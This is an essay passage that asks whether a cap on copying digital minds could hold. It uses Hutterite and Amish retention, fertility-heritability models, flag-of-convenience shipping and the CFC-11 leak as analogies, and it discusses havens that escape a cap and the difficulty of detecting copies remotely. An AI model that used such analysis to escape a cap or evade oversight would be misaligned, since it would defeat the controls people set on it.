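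A high birth rate may not last two centuries. The Hutterites' fell by more than half between the middle of the 20th century and 1990. In 1994, Hanson mentioned the worry that small minorities who value very large families might come to dominate the population. His example was the Hutterites, with an average of nine children per family for a century, but that average was already out of date. *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing, 1980) found that the natural increase of Hutterites in Alberta had fallen from 41.5 per thousand in 1950 to 35.5 in 1971. Women were marrying almost three years later, and the proportion still single after 30 had nearly tripled.

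Hutterites own their property in common, and a colony that nears 150 people has to buy land, put up buildings and divide its assets before half its members can move out. Steven Nolt, who directed the census, suggests in Anabaptist World that the standard layout of colonies may now hold family size down, because a couple can't add a room as an Amish family would. If so, the Hutterites resemble copies of digital minds more closely than the Amish do, since somebody has to pay for hardware before a copy can run.

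### Children who leave

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built Darwin's argument into the United Nations' population projections. The UN assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it hovers around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced that average with an equation that biologists use for inherited traits:

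change in fertility per generation = h² × (average size of the family children come from − average fertility)

The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between people that genes account for. Collins and Page set it at 0.3, the middle of the range in studies of twins and families. The bracket is positive because large families supply more of the children. If women have two children on average, the typical child grows up in a family of about three, so the bracket is about 1 and fertility rises by about 0.3 children per generation. With this adjustment, their median projection for 2100 is 12.4 billion people instead of 11.3 billion, and the chance that world population stabilises this century is under 5%.

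Under the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the bracket always equals one, so their equation predicts that fertility in countries with low birth rates will rise by 0.3 a generation, whatever else happens. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that rich countries have experienced the opposite for half a century. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life might delay the rise, but they leave these out of their equation.

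Arenberg and colleagues offer a simpler model with two types of people. Let F be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and p the chance that a daughter keeps her mother's preference. If nobody switches in the other direction, the high-fertility type shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

A group whose women have 1.2 daughters each is above replacement, but if only 80% of the daughters follow their mothers, p × F is 0.96 and the group slowly disappears. Elizabethtown College puts Amish retention at 85% or more. With about 2.5 daughters per family, p × F is at least 2.1, well above 1. Hutterite retention was 98% into the 1970s and has since fallen, though Nolt still considers it high.

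Birth rates and retention can both change. Arenberg and colleagues found that birth rates fell in 46 of the 48 developing countries they examined. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups, and birth rates fell in all of them, including those with the largest families. Retention, by contrast, can rise. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites a case study in which the proportion of Amish children who stayed rose from under 80% in the 1930s to 90% in 2000. We would expect this if the families most inclined to leave had already left, but the study covers only one community and other explanations are possible.

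Hanson has become less sure of the Darwinian story for humans. In 1994 he found it hard to see how values could resist selection in the long run. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he finds it suspicious that selection is supposed to reverse falling fertility now, when it didn't visibly do so in ancient Greece or Rome, or in the last few centuries. A commenter who says he co-wrote the heritability paper replied that anyone who expects a long decline has to explain how culture keeps cancelling an effect that accumulates. I think both have a point, and the Hutterites don't settle the question, because their decline began only about two generations ago.

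### Would exact copies leave?

Exact copies start with a retention rate of 100%, because a mind that wants more copies of itself produces another that wants the same. Hanson argued that copying would pass on values so reliably that outside ideas would interfere less than they do with children. Copying also removes the delay that has protected everyone else. A human generation lasts 25 or 30 years, long enough for customs to change before selection has had much effect, but a copy can pay for another copy as soon as it has earned the money.

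Hanson expected copied minds' values to drift with age and under extreme circumstances, though an operator could limit the drift by making every new copy from the same saved file. A fast-growing population can also keep growing despite some losses. If each mind pays for two successors and a tenth of them refuse to continue, the growth factor, p × F, is 1.8. The population grows as long as fewer than half refuse.

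Exact copying doesn't address the other objection, that the group's own birth rate may fall, and it might make a fall more abrupt. Hutterite families got smaller over decades, one couple at a time. If low wages convince one contract lawyer that another copy isn't worth making, a million copies of her in the same position may reach the same conclusion that week. Other lineages would then take over the work, if any were willing.

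The copies may not be the ones who decide whether to make more copies. If owners decide, copying continues only while the owners' plans and the haven's laws stay the same, and exact copying doesn't make either more stable. Suppose, for illustration, that the haven has a 2% chance each year of adopting a cap. It then has a 90% chance of remaining a haven for five years but only a 36% chance for fifty. Exact copying therefore largely answers the demographers' objection if a takeover needs a few years, but if it needs a century, the objection applies to the haven much as it does to the Amish.

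### Ships that change flags

Ship registration is relevant to relocation. Every merchant ship sails under some country's flag, and that country's law governs the ship at sea. In recent years, UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, has reported that Liberia and Panama each register roughly a sixth of the world's shipping tonnage, and the Marshall Islands about an eighth. Other countries built and bought these fleets. Companies in Greece, China and Japan own the most ships, and yards in China, South Korea and Japan build nearly all the new ones.

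The three countries attracted ships by opening their registers to foreigners. An owner pays modest fees, owes little or no tax to the flag state on shipping profits, and may hire a crew from anywhere. A flag state doesn't need a maritime bureaucracy, since companies based in Virginia run both the Liberian and the Marshallese registers. Liberia opened its register in 1948, and within about twenty years it was the largest in the world.

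The earlier relocation formula can produce this result with no growth gap. If the three registers are treated as a single haven that started from nothing in 1948, it would reach 45% today by drawing away about 0.8% of everyone else's tonnage each year, a loss that a government would hardly notice in any one year. The calculation is rough, because Panama already had a sizeable register and the early losses were much faster.

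The comparison with ships is weakest on the point that matters most for a cap, which is how easily people can move out of its reach. A ship can change flags by paperwork and continue the same voyage, but escaping a cap on hardware means moving chips across a border or building a data centre there. A cap based on where hardware is located is therefore much harder to escape than a rule based on registration. In orbit, however, the law does follow registration, and a small state could sell satellite registrations much as Liberia does for ships.

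Other governments recovered some control over the ships, even though they did not get them back. A ship has to call at ports, where authorities can inspect it against international safety and pollution rules, whatever its flag, and detain it if it fails. A bloc could treat the haven's exports similarly by admitting only services from data centres that respected the cap. It would have to verify that from a distance, though, because a digital lawyer could serve clients in the bloc without ever physically entering it.

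### A leak that did not multiply

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase it out, and almost all production was supposed to end by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. It restricts trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers.

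In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, while governments were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source, and other chemicals in the same air samples suggested it was in eastern Asia.

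A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was between 40% and 60% of the global rise. They couldn't locate the rest, because much of the world is too far from any station. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

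This episode is relevant to leaks that don't compound, such as chips that reach a haven without factories. A tonne of CFC-11 doesn't produce more CFC-11, and it breaks down after about 50 years on average. Had the extra emissions continued forever at 13,000 tonnes a year, the extra gas in the air would have levelled off at around 650,000 tonnes. A slow response was also less dangerous than it would be with a leak that compounds. The first report of the rise was published about six years after it began, and in that time a population that doubles every nine months would grow 256-fold.

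Effective coverage also fell short of legal coverage in this case. There was no haven outside the protocol, and the leak came from inside a member state. Trade limits can get countries to join, but they don't stop a foam factory from buying a cheaper banned ingredient from a nearby supplier.

Two features of CFC-11 made it easier to control than copying digital minds would be. Industry had affordable substitutes, so governments gave up little by agreeing to limits. A cap on digital minds would have the same advantage only if mindless software could do the same work. CFC-11 also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a few stations can detect cheating almost anywhere without anyone's permission. Running a digital mind uses power and produces heat, but these wouldn't distinguish it from other software running on the same chips.

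### When nobody defects

In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why regulation in one country so often holds back a technology everywhere, when competition should make other countries keener to pursue it. Most of the world copied American rules on aircraft and radio spectrum. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it didn't. In early 2020, health authorities that had planned to treat the new virus like earlier ones changed course within weeks, nearly all in the same direction.

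He attributes this to a worldwide culture that regulators belong to. Influential people in many countries talk to one another and reach a consensus, and officials follow it because they get far more blame for a failure if they were doing something unusual. He compares this to a band of foragers, who settle disputes by gossip and don't need a chief. If he is right, a copying cap might cover nearly all of the world's compute without a singleton, or even much of a treaty.

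Hanson offers these cases as illustrations and documents few of them. Sweden kept much of its society open in 2020 while its neighbours closed theirs. He concedes that nuclear power may be a special case, since the major powers had military reasons to control it. In the comments, readers proposed more ordinary explanations, such as regulators everywhere reacting to the same disasters and settling on similar good practice. An addition to the post, credited to John Nye, fits digital minds rather well. He suggests that only a few countries can pursue a new technology at first, so they write the first rules, and by the time others can take part, cautious officials don't want to defy a standard that most of the world has adopted.

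Hanson's observation about regulators is hard to reconcile with his 1994 prediction that some country would develop uploads whatever the others did. The prediction is very plausible if governments decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 190 governments has a 2% chance of allowing unlimited copying. The chance that at least one allows it is then 98%. But most of those countries have hardly any compute. If only ten have enough to matter, the chance falls to 18%, and it is lower still if they tend to follow one another. The 98% figure assumes that governments decide independently, and Hanson's observation is evidence against that.

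The money at stake probably also matters. A country that permitted human cloning would earn very little from it and take a lot of blame. Liberia earns fees by registering foreign-owned ships, and governments have not agreed to close registers like Liberia's. Uploads who could do most human jobs would be worth far more than a shipping register, so the 1994 prediction looks stronger if only minds can do those jobs. If mindless software can do them too, a country would gain little by allowing copying when others forbid it, and copying looks more like cloning.

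Hanson himself doesn't expect the consensus to survive the arrival of emulations. In *The World Forager Elite*, he suggests that an age of emulated people would probably weaken the forager values behind it. He also observes that policy has varied much more over time than from place to place. This makes a lone haven from a cap less likely, but if influential opinion turned against the cap, governments might drop it nearly all at once, just as they adopted it.
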